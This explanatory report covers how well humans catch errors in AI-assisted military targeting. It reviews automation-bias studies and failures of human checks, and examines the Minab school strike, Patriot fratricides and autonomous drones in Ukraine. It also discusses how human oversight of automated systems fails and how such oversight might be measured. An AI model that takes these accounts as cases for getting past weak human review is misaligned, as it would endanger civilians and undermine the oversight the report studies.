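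In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, took the same test. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 people from the earlier sample who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could work out the right answer from the picture, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 percent of the time, and the comparison group did so 9.0 percent of the time. These percentages seem to be based on all rounds with AI advice, and about half of that advice was correct. When Kahn and colleagues counted only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for practice scores and other differences, the estimates were 8.3 percent for the cadets and 18.2 percent for the comparison group.

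Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of cases, and they interpret this as a sign that aversion is the more common problem. But judging by the same denominators, this figure seems to include people who had already answered correctly and had nothing to change. They acknowledge that they cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in a first answer. The finding that cadets were misled less often than the public is firmer, although it may not hold for officers in a war, since the cadets were volunteers taking a survey for bonus points.

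In both aircraft experiments, participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice. This probably protected them from over-reliance, since *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this order reduced it. An officer who works through a machine's list sees the machine's answer first, so the experiments may understate over-reliance among such officers.

Answering first is only a partial protection, though. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked people to tell enemy combatants from civilians in a simulation with uncertain images. A robot then commented on their choice, disagreeing at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their identification about 58 percent of the time, according to the Houston Herald. It made little difference whether the robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen, and a plain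 text interface also swayed people. The images were hard to judge, which may explain why random advice had so much more influence here than among the cadets.

The study closest to real targeting suggests that people don't simply defer to the software. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of a military targeting system and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially when many civilians might die. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) reports that the team found no evidence of automation bias, and that the gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. He complains that legal scholars have repeated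 the claim that people rubber-stamp AI recommendations so often that it risks becoming conventional wisdom without evidence.

That is a fair complaint, and the study is serious evidence against the view that soldiers simply obey software. But it compared how willing people were to approve a strike, which does not establish the catch rate. A reviewer who refuses more strikes does not necessarily refuse the mistaken ones. A reader of *AI for Military Support* (Schneier on Security, 2026), a blog post about the study, wondered whether participants behaved differently because they knew researchers were watching. Shereshevsky himself calls the work a single study with clear limitations.

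Smaller studies also found that people were wary of machine advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military ethical decisions, no participant with a robot adviser reported following it blindly, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." People can misjudge what influenced them, but the Australian Army Research Centre watched participants in realistic simulations and likewise concluded that they may give a system's data little weight.

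Together, these results suggest that blind obedience to software is less universal than critics often assume. They are weaker evidence of how people behave over a long shift, because the cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes and did not come close to reproducing a night of reviewing hundreds of names while a superior asks for more.

### What doctors do with wrong advice

Medicine offers better measurements of the catch rate, because researchers can compare a doctor's answer with a known diagnosis. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms for signs of cancer. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

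| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is in effect the rate at which radiologists caught the AI's errors. If targeting officers did as well as the very experienced radiologists, about 55 of 100 wrong nominations would get through. If they did only as well as the inexperienced ones, about 80 would. These numbers can't be applied directly to a war, or even to a hospital, because the AI was simulated and wrong unusually often. But the radiologists were trained for this task and could see the evidence, and they still missed most of the errors.

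*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study with 223 health professionals, which also found that correct advice helped greatly and wrong advice pushed accuracy well below the level people reached without advice. The review adds that people defer more when an answer is harder to check. A list of suspected militants is hard to check, because an officer may need a new source, a drone and several days to verify one name.

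Trials with language models have mostly measured whether doctors do better overall. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes three of them. In 2024, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning. In a trial published in 2025, it raised their scores on patient-care tasks, but they took longer. In a 2026 trial, AI help improved diagnosis whether the doctor or the machine gave the first opinion, but the two together did not reliably beat the machine alone. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) states both a benefit and a risk in its title. Fluent, confident prose may make false reliance more likely, though *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had tested this directly. This matters for targeting if, as Air Force Times reports, Maven uses Claude to draft the legal justification that an officer then reads.

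A more accurate machine can make its reviewers worse at catching its mistakes. A 2016 research review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found more automation-bias errors when an aid was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose better software cuts the error rate from 10 percent to 2, and reviewers who rarely see a mistake now catch 10 percent of them instead of 50. Wrong targets that get through fall from 5 percent of nominations to 1.8 percent. That improvement comes entirely from the software, and the reviewers now remove only 2 wrong targets in every 1,000 nominations, down from 50.

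The evidence is mixed on whether time pressure makes people rely more on automation. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, cites one experiment in which it did and another in which people relied on automation less. Someone in a hurry may ignore the machine and go with a first impression. But nobody can look up independent evidence about a stranger in 20 seconds, whether or not they trust the software.

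### The warnings a trader clicked away

Citigroup's oversized share order of May 2022 is an unusually well-documented case of a failed approval, because two regulators reconstructed it minute by minute. A person made the mistake and the software flagged it, the reverse of their roles in Gaza.

The FCA reports that the pop-up warning appeared at 8:56 in the morning and that the trader placed the order within the same minute. Reading the pop-up's 711 messages at one per second would have taken almost 12 minutes. People who often see harmless warnings also learn to dismiss them, and *Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms are a common reason why people stop using an aid properly. However, the confirmation screen that followed was short, and it showed a total of about $196 billion, some 3,400 times the amount the trader meant to sell. Having too much to read is a less plausible explanation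 for the trader's failure to react to that total.

Other people were also supposed to be watching. It was a public holiday in Britain, and the team that monitored the bank's own trades had handed over to another desk at 8:48, eight minutes before the order, because staff were on leave. That desk, which mostly watched clients' orders, did not pass on any of the basket's 284 information alerts or the alerts about suspended orders. A third group, responsible for electronic trading risks, had a system that filtered out all but eight of the information alerts. The group emailed the second desk at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, got no answer, and followed up four hours later. While the shares were being sold, staff at the bank were checking newswires to find out why European prices had dropped.

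A holiday rota, a filter and an unread email together disabled a series of supposedly independent checks, each of which should have caught part of what the last one missed. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades. The FCA fined it £27.8 million, and the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority another £33.9 million.

### People shoot the wrong people too

A reviewer who misses most errors may still be better than none, and an error-prone machine may still be better than an unaided person. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading an American Ranger platoon in the mountains of Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, snipers reported movement through their scopes, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorized them to fire, but they fired on the wrong location. Two Rangers were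 wounded, and one of them nearly lost his eyesight.

No software chose that target. Ramos trusted three human sources who agreed, much as a reviewer may trust a screen. He accepts that a system that combined sensor data and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. But he opposes letting a machine decide in close ground combat, because he thinks computers lack the judgment to read intent in a street full of civilians. His story supports the first point better than the second, since the failure was one of human judgment.

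People can also overrule a machine that is right. When the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, according to Kahn and colleagues, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. A fair test would compare the errors that people alone, software alone and the two together make on the same targets.

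### When an oversight rule makes things worse

Lawmakers often respond to worries about software by requiring that a human supervise it. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such laws, proposals and guidance documents, mainly for civilian uses such as courts, policing and welfare. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, others insist that officials be free to override it, and the most demanding call for "meaningful" oversight without defining it precisely.

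Green argues that most of the evidence is against all three. A nominal human signature is enough to escape a ban on "solely" automated decisions. Officials who are free to override software often use that discretion badly. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct at three times the true rate. American judges regularly override risk scores, but often to detain people the score would have released, and their overrides are harsher when the defendant is Black. Automation bias persists even after people are trained and told to verify the machine's output.

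Green concludes from this that oversight is worse than weak, because it helps governments keep using flawed algorithms. When people object to such an algorithm, the government answers that a human will make the final decision. This weakens the objection without correcting the errors, and it shifts blame from the agency that bought the system to the official who approved its output. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), the state's supreme court had serious doubts about software that predicts reoffending, but allowed judges to use it in sentencing because they kept the discretion to disagree with it. Green suggests that without that reassurance, governments would have to fix such tools or stop using them.

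The argument depends on the claim that people can't supervise algorithms, which is too strong as a general rule. Green cites an exception, a child welfare office in Pennsylvania whose staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and the cadets resisted most of the wrong advice they received. But Green's narrower point is sound, since a rule that requires a human without checking how many errors that person catches can be satisfied by someone who catches none. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses at a US congressional hearing in September told lawmakers that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions.

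Green would still allow human review, but an agency would first have to justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works. The agency could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved that justification. A military could produce the evidence, but it would be very unlikely to publish the details of its targeting software, so a legislative committee with security clearance would probably have to review and approve the justification instead.

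### Designing a review that can say no

The later War on the Rocks article also argues that existing review cannot keep up with AI-assisted targeting, but calls for armed forces to redesign it. It suggests using AI as a "red team" that challenges each recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds before a commander decides. This could help reviewers handle the volume of recommendations. It could also repeat the original mistake if it relied on the same outdated records as the nominating software, and a language model may also accept what it is given too readily. *Trusting the Tool* examines this problem in models that check computer code with the help of another program. A useful red team would need its own data, and someone would have to measure how often it was right.

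The experiments suggest some cheaper changes. Reviewers could record their own judgment from the raw evidence before they see the machine's score. This takes longer, so it would require more staff or fewer targets. Refusing should also take no more work than approving. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 participants, who corrected fewer of an AI's data-labeling mistakes when a correction took extra effort. An officer who can approve with one click but must write a page to refuse is in a similar position, and also has a superior waiting for the decision.

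Explanations are a less certain remedy. They made Israeli personnel more willing to accept the software's recommendations, which is an improvement only when the recommendations are right. *AI Consilium* reports that visual explanations did not undo the harm from biased advice among clinicians. *Trusting the Tool* cites research that may explain these results. It found that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make the answer easy to check. An explanation such as "this phone was at the launch site on Tuesday" gives an officer something to verify, unlike "high risk score."

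Armed forces could also track how often reviewers reject nominations. A rejection rate near zero is a warning sign, and under European guidance that Green discusses, near-constant agreement is a reason to regard a decision as fully automated. But two reviewers with the same rejection rate can catch very different numbers of errors. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 nominations are wrong and two reviewers each reject 100. One rejects at random and catches 10 of the wrong ones, so 90 of the 900 approved targets are wrong, the same 10 percent as before review. The other catches 60, which leaves 40 wrong targets among 900, or 4.4 percent. To tell the two apart, a force would need to slip nominations it knows are wrong into the queue and count how many each reviewer rejects.

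Even a reviewer who caught every wrong target would not limit how many lawful targets an army attacks. Shereshevsky considers this the deeper risk, though he presents it as theory, not a finding. The law permits but does not require attacks on lawful targets, and in the past armies left many alone partly because they could not find them all. If software finds 50 a day where people found 100 a year, a reviewer can approve each strike correctly while the total destruction grows far beyond what was once possible. He and Yuval Shany have proposed stricter limits on civilian harm for software-assisted strikes, or allowing such strikes only against high-value targets. He concedes that "high-value" is hard to define and that the rule could tempt a defender to place more of its forces among civilians.

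## How a wrong target passed every check at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first morning of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab while children were in class. The missiles appear to have hit where American staff aimed them. US military records still listed the building as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful branch of Iran's armed forces, although it had been a school for years.

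Satellite images, videos, munitions analysis and witnesses show fairly well what happened at the site. Outsiders know much less about what happened inside US Central Command, which carried out the strike, because the Pentagon has not published its inquiry. The fullest account comes from unnamed officials involved in that inquiry who spoke to Bloomberg. The Los Angeles Times also ran Bloomberg's report, as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

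### The strike and the dead

A fact-finding mission created by the UN Human Rights Council concluded that the school building was "the intended point of impact", and ruled out a stray missile or damage from a strike next door. *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (YAC News, 2026) reports that the mission counted seven detonation points across the school and the neighboring naval base. Two munitions hit the school a short time apart, the first on the lower floor and the second on the upper floor, where children had moved. The Intercept (2026) noted that the United States is the only party to the war that uses Tomahawks. These findings do not show that the people who chose the building knew it was a school.

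The monitoring group Airwars (2026) counted at least 157 dead and 95 wounded. Its count is probably the most reliable because it identified victims by name, partly by reconstructing family trees. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) attributes the same death toll to the UN mission, but a UN News summary carried in Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) gives only "more than 150", including about 120 children. Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that 123 of the 157 were children, fifteen of them six years old, and that Minab's prosecutor put the total at 156. In March, Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) gave a higher toll of at least 168, citing UN and Iranian officials, and The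 Independent's *Old intelligence and AI?* (2026) traced a figure of 175 to Iran's ambassador to the UN.

### The old label and the 2019 note

The school building once belonged to the base. An Associated Press investigation in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that it was separated from the base and converted more than a decade ago. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, cited by Military Times, found that a wall separating the two sites appeared between 2013 and 2016. These changes could be discovered without secret intelligence. A commercial satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground, and the school had a website and was active on social media.

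Intelligence analysts are supposed to notice such changes and correct the record. Bloomberg reported that an analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The main database therefore kept the old classification. The Defense Intelligence Agency oversees both that database, known as MIDB, and its delayed replacement, MARS. According to The Decoder, when Bloomberg asked about the flaws, the agency did not directly address them and instead pointed to the thorough work of its analysts.

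Of the internal details reported, the outdated classification is the best supported. In March, CNN's sources said Central Command had created the coordinates from old Defense Intelligence Agency data, and people briefed on the preliminary inquiry told The New York Times (2026) that they did not yet know who had failed to verify the data. The evidence for the analyst's note is weaker because it comes from Bloomberg's unnamed sources.

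A recent photograph could still have exposed the error, but targeting officials used seven-year-old satellite imagery that did not show the school, according to a New York Times report cited in NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. This is a little puzzling, because the school's walls and playground markings were visible in 2018 and should have appeared in imagery from 2019. The pictures may have been older or less sharp than the report suggests, or staff may have mistaken the school for a base because they expected to see one.

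According to *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters article in The Straits Times, the UN mission reported that the United States relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and did not adequately verify it. That would be a different mistake from leaving an old label in a database, since a tip about a commander's whereabouts is normally recent. Both could be true if the label put the building on file and the tip made it urgent, but that is only a guess.

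The UN mission found no evidence of military use of the school, which it called a clearly identifiable civilian object. The Yeshiva World's *CENTCOM Chief* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress in May that the inquiry was "complex" because the school sat on an active cruise missile site. Missiles on the neighboring base could have made the base a lawful target, but not the separate, walled-off school.

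### Hours of work in a few minutes

In the last days of February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault, and the Pentagon looked for strikes that would paralyze Iran's military before it could respond. The Revolutionary Guard's navy was a high-priority target. According to officials cited by Bloomberg, the Minab site was entered into Maven with its old classification and became one of the recommended targets for the first day.

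Staff had previously spent hours preparing such lists, including judging how each target served the aims of the operation. Before the attack on Iran, Maven reduced much of this work to several minutes. The slower process gave staff more chances to notice an error but did not require them to look for one. Spending longer with an outdated record may not reveal that it is outdated, so the lost time mattered only if staff would have used some of it to check another source, such as a new satellite image or a street map.

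American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. One wrong target in 1,000 is an error rate of only 0.1 percent, so a commander could have great confidence in the list as a whole and still destroy a school. Checking every target was still possible. If comparing each one with a recent image took ten minutes (an assumed figure), 1,000 targets would need 167 person-hours, or about 14 people working one 12-hour shift. Much of this could have been done weeks earlier, because buildings do not move. The rush helps explain why nobody caught the error in February, but not why the record had been wrong since about 2017.

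Further reviews followed the list. American targeting traditionally involves imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews as well as intelligence analysts. What each of them saw in this case is not public. If they all worked from the same entry, their reviews added little protection. A lawyer who reads that a building is a Revolutionary Guard facility will probably find no legal objection to attacking it, and a launch crew has even less reason to doubt the coordinates it receives.

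### The warning that Maven was not built to give

Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command personnel expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence behind a target. The officials did not know why the personnel expected this. Missing a problem because an automated system did not warn of it is automation bias by omission.

A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was not responsible for checking the data fed into Maven or finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software had failed. Two people familiar with Palantir's Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data. They added that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them.

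This defense is reasonable up to a point, since a company that supplies a map display is not normally to blame when a customer enters the wrong address. But Maven also recommended targets, and people tend to trust a recommendation more than a display. Palantir also had employees, some of them former senior officers, at Central Command's headquarters in Tampa to keep the software running. Their presence gave the company a good opportunity to make clear what Maven did not check. It is not publicly known whether anyone there knew of the misunderstanding.

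After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for facts that would disqualify it and flag errors that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some anomalies, so such a check was technically possible, at least by then. But the new version might not have saved the school. The Minab entry could be consistent and still wrong, so a program that looked for contradictions only within the main database might have passed it. To catch the error, the program would have needed the analyst's note, a recent image or some other outside source.

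The Decoder describes a proposal for software that would automatically compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person. This might well have worked for a school with its own website. It would help less with a clinic in a private house or a building full of displaced families. A tool that catches the easy cases could also encourage staff to stop looking for the hard ones, and they seem to have done something similar with the original Maven.

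### The civilian-harm review that nobody carried out

The Pentagon once had staff whose job was to ask who else might be in or near a target. The Biden administration expanded this work after a drone strike in Kabul hit a misidentified target and killed ten civilians in August 2021. The teams mapped the civilian surroundings of a target, estimated how many noncombatants were present and suggested less dangerous ways to attack it.

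Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismantled most of these units. People with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that he cut staff across several teams by about 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people, and that Central Command's team went from ten people to one. Asia Times reports that Central Command refilled "a handful" of posts for the Iran campaign. The Pentagon cannot formally close its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence without Congress's approval, but Bryant, a former targeting specialist who told ProPublica he had worked there as a senior adviser, says the center has no mission, mandate or budget.

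No member of a civilian-harm team reviewed the Minab site before the strike. The officials blamed both a lack of staff and a decision to leave the team out of planning and operations. Rehiring nine people would not have helped if nobody had asked them to review the site. Such reviews had become routine in recent years but were never mandatory.

The officials Bloomberg cited were unsure whether a review would have raised doubts about the site. A review seems to have been one of the better chances to catch the error, because mapping civilian life around a target means looking beyond the target's own file. At the assumed ten minutes per target, the original ten-person team could have done a basic check of 1,000 targets in two 12-hour shifts, while one person would have needed 14 shifts. A proper assessment would take much longer, so even the full team would have had to start early or focus on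 targets near homes, schools and hospitals. The site might have been among those targets, since it was beside a naval base in a town.

### Two inquiries

In September 2026, the UN mission reported "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. That standard is weaker than the proof a criminal court would require. The mission reached the same conclusion about a strike on a sports center in Lamerd that killed 22 people, though Central Command denies striking that city. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) quotes the mission's conclusion that the failure to identify the school at Minab went "beyond mere negligence" and that the United States had acted recklessly. In the mission's view, the United States knew when it attacked that there was a substantial risk the building was civilian.

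The mission's chair, Sara Hossain, told the Human Rights Council that investigators had no access to Iran (UN Geneva, *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran*, 2026). They interviewed 73 witnesses, but not all of them witnessed the strike, because the report also covers the Iranian government's violent repression of protesters. Shalev reports that the mission wrote to Washington three times and got no reply. The mission cited civil society organizations that considered outdated intelligence the most likely explanation. Its report is strong evidence that someone aimed at the school and that the building was recognizable as one. It is weaker evidence about what American officers knew, and it does not independently confirm Bloomberg's account of Maven.

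The Pentagon's inquiry could answer those questions. A general from outside Central Command led it and submitted a first version in April, lawmakers said in a report carried by Egypt Independent. In May, Cooper told Congress that the inquiry "correlated" the strike with an American missile, which is close to admitting responsibility but does not publicly accept it. Some personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible, officials told Bloomberg, yet in July President Trump was still saying that nobody would ever be able to establish what had happened.

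In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold the findings until after the elections at the earliest. By early December, there was no sign that the Pentagon had published the report. A House defense bill would require the Pentagon to give the final version to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion. That deadline may have little effect while the Pentagon maintains that the investigation is ongoing, and giving the report to the committee would not make it public.

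### Whether AI caused the error

Cooper said that humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision at Minab. In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, former military officials blamed outdated data that people had supplied to Maven.

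No public evidence contradicts the claim that a person approved the strike. But more than 120 House Democrats had asked the Pentagon in March whether a human verified that the target was accurate. That question is more useful, because an officer can approve a strike without verifying the target. Petraeus's remark adds little to the evidence, since he was stating a belief about an operation that took place long after he had retired.

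The evidence is against the claim that AI caused the error, if that means software mistook a school for a base. The false classification came from a human-run database and probably dated from before the wall went up, which would make it older than Project Maven. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company and has no inside knowledge of the strike, told Military Times that it was almost certainly an attack on coordinates people had supplied. A force without AI could have made the same mistake, as American forces did when they misidentified their target in Kabul.

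The claim that AI merely sped up an ordinary intelligence failure is closer to the truth, but it omits that some staff, according to Bloomberg's officials, relied on Maven for a check it did not perform. If they would otherwise have checked the data themselves, the software removed a safeguard as well as saving time. Nobody has shown that they would have, and there is reason to doubt it because the record stayed wrong for years.

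Maven may also have affected when the attack happened. Suppose, for illustration, that without it American forces could have struck only about 100 targets on the first day instead of 1,000. The school might still have been among them, since the Guard's navy was a priority. But if it had been hit on the second or third day, far fewer children would probably have been inside, because families were already rushing to the school to take them home when the missiles hit.

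## Weapons that choose the target after launch

The missiles that hit the school in Minab flew to coordinates that people had given them. Other weapons carry a description of a target rather than its coordinates. After launch, they search for something that matches the description, within limits on area and time that people set beforehand.

The number of wrong attacks to expect is roughly

*n* × *p*

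where *n* is the number of harmless objects the sensors examine and *p* is the share of them that the software mistakes for targets. Limits on area and time keep *n* small, and a narrow description keeps *p* small. Suppose the software mistakes one civilian truck in 1,000 for a military one. A group of drones that passes 50 civilian trucks will probably attack none of them, but over a city with 5,000 trucks, the same software would mark about five.

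### Air defense with a person watching

Air defense systems have worked this way for decades, usually under human supervision. The American Patriot system tracks objects by radar and classifies each one by its flight path and other characteristics. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), a memoir by an Army psychologist who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes an automatic mode in which the system fires unless an operator stops it, and the operator can still abort the missile in flight.

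Engineers took Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an earlier system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost nothing harmless flies at that height, so *n* was close to zero, and in a nuclear war people would have tolerated mistakes. Patriot works lower down, among ordinary aircraft. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode, but reversed this during the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to handle each step.

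### Two allied jets shot down in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft, killing three crew members. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March 2003. As it began its descent, its flight path matched Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically and got no reply. The Patriot crew believed a missile was coming straight at them and fired.

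The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the US Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and the training had spent little time on false alarms.

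The inquiry also listed failures that no operator could have corrected in a minute. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide rather than just those Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault that its crew didn't know about, and the battery lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted way of identifying friendly aircraft. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could see little of the wider air picture. The British summary calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that the computer fired by itself.

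US Central Command blamed the misidentification on the Tornado's faulty equipment, the American Forces Press Service (2004) reported. It concluded that the crew that shot it down had acted in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, and it disciplined nobody. The British explanation is more convincing, because one broken transponder should not be enough to get an aircraft shot down.

The second aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18, which Patriot missiles destroyed near Karbala on 2 April, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to Central Command's account, reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, the command center accepted this, and seconds later a second battery made the same mistake. The matching reports made the batteries and the command center "increasingly confident",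 and the command center ordered two missiles launched. The second battery's report increased confidence but added little independent evidence, as would a second reviewer reading the same screen.

Hawley gives a different account. After the Tornado was shot down, commanders put the launchers on standby so that someone would take a second look before the system could fire. When radar interference produced a false missile track, the officer in charge ordered the launchers back to "ready", meaning only to prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. There was no missile to hit, and the interceptor's seeker found the jet.

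If Hawley is right, nobody decided to shoot, and the precaution that commanders had just added triggered the shot. Neither account gives the number of seconds the operators had. Hawley reports that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, while Central Command said no discipline was warranted. Both statements can be true if someone higher up rejected the recommendation.

### One mistake in 20,000 flights

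Patriot's error rate in 2003 depends heavily on the denominator. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, counted some 41,000 coalition flights during the campaign. Two wrongful shootdowns in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000. But Patriot engaged only nine real missiles, so Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, calculates that 2 of its 11 engagements, or 18 percent, hit friendly aircraft. The same base-rate effect puts many innocent people on lists of suspected militants.

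The board judged eight of Patriot's nine missile intercepts successful and the ninth probably so. It thought the system's largely automatic operation would suit a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to airspace crowded with friendly aircraft, and it recommended giving operators more control.

Hawley doubts that a person at the controls is enough. People are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right. The general who asked for a review of the shootdowns described the operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Tests before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training didn't cover this. In Hawley's view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

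The Army later taught crews to question the system's classifications, but DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, still found the training inadequate for complex engagements after tests in 2013. Hawley wrote four years later that similar incidents kept occurring in trials. Other air defenses have the same problem. In December 2024 the cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 returning to its carrier while Yemen's Houthis were attacking the carrier group, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*.

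In April 2003, the Air Force applied a stricter remedy by barring Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defense. The units fired no more missiles in that campaign, so they hit no more friendly aircraft. But getting permission often takes longer than a ballistic missile's flight allows, and it was lucky that Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles. Despite the criticism, Hawley still favors automatic operation against a mass missile attack, because a person approving each shot could not keep up.

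### Why jamming moves the choice onto the drone

In air defense, people are removed from the decision because they are too slow. On the Ukrainian front, the reason is more often jamming, which cuts the radio link that carries the pilot's live video and controls. Jamming is strongest close to the jammer, so the link tends to fail just as the drone nears a defended target. Drone pilots have also become prime targets, according to the New York Times investigation *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026).

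Some ways around jamming leave the choice of target with a person. Some drones trail a fiber-optic cable, which a radio jammer can't affect. Others fly to preset coordinates, which works only if the target stays put. A third method is terminal guidance, in which the pilot picks a target on the screen and the drone flies the last stretch alone. The NZ Herald described a demonstration in which the founder of the Ukrainian company Vyriy rode a motorcycle down a dirt path while a drone locked on to him and followed him by camera. By January 2026 both armies were using drones that could complete the final seconds of an attack themselves, according to Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026).

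Following a target is much easier for software than choosing one. With terminal guidance, a person has already looked at a particular truck and decided to attack it, so the software only has to keep tracking it. This can still go wrong, because the lock may slip to something nearby, or a family may walk up to the truck after the link is lost. A drone that chooses its own target also has to work out whether the truck is military.

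Jamming fully explains why drones have terminal guidance, but only partly explains why they would choose their own targets. If the link fails before the pilot has found a target, the drone must either choose one itself or abandon the mission, which would lose only the drone.

At least one Ukrainian company has tried letting drones choose their own targets. Its owner, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, told New Scientist about a battlefield test in 2024. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that ten quadcopters flew toward the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and killed two Russian soldiers. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed." He added that the company had not repeated the trial.

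This account comes from a single manufacturer. The drones sent back no video, so the count of two deaths must come from some other observation. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test and officially says it fields no weapons that select and engage targets without a person. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) points out that weapons without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, which makes violations harder to prove and easier to deny.

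### The gas station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian Molniya drone flew toward a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, crashed into a wall and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and forensic investigators told Kramer that operators had programmed the drone to fly to the station, and that it then chose its own target there, most likely propane tanks. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS said it would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

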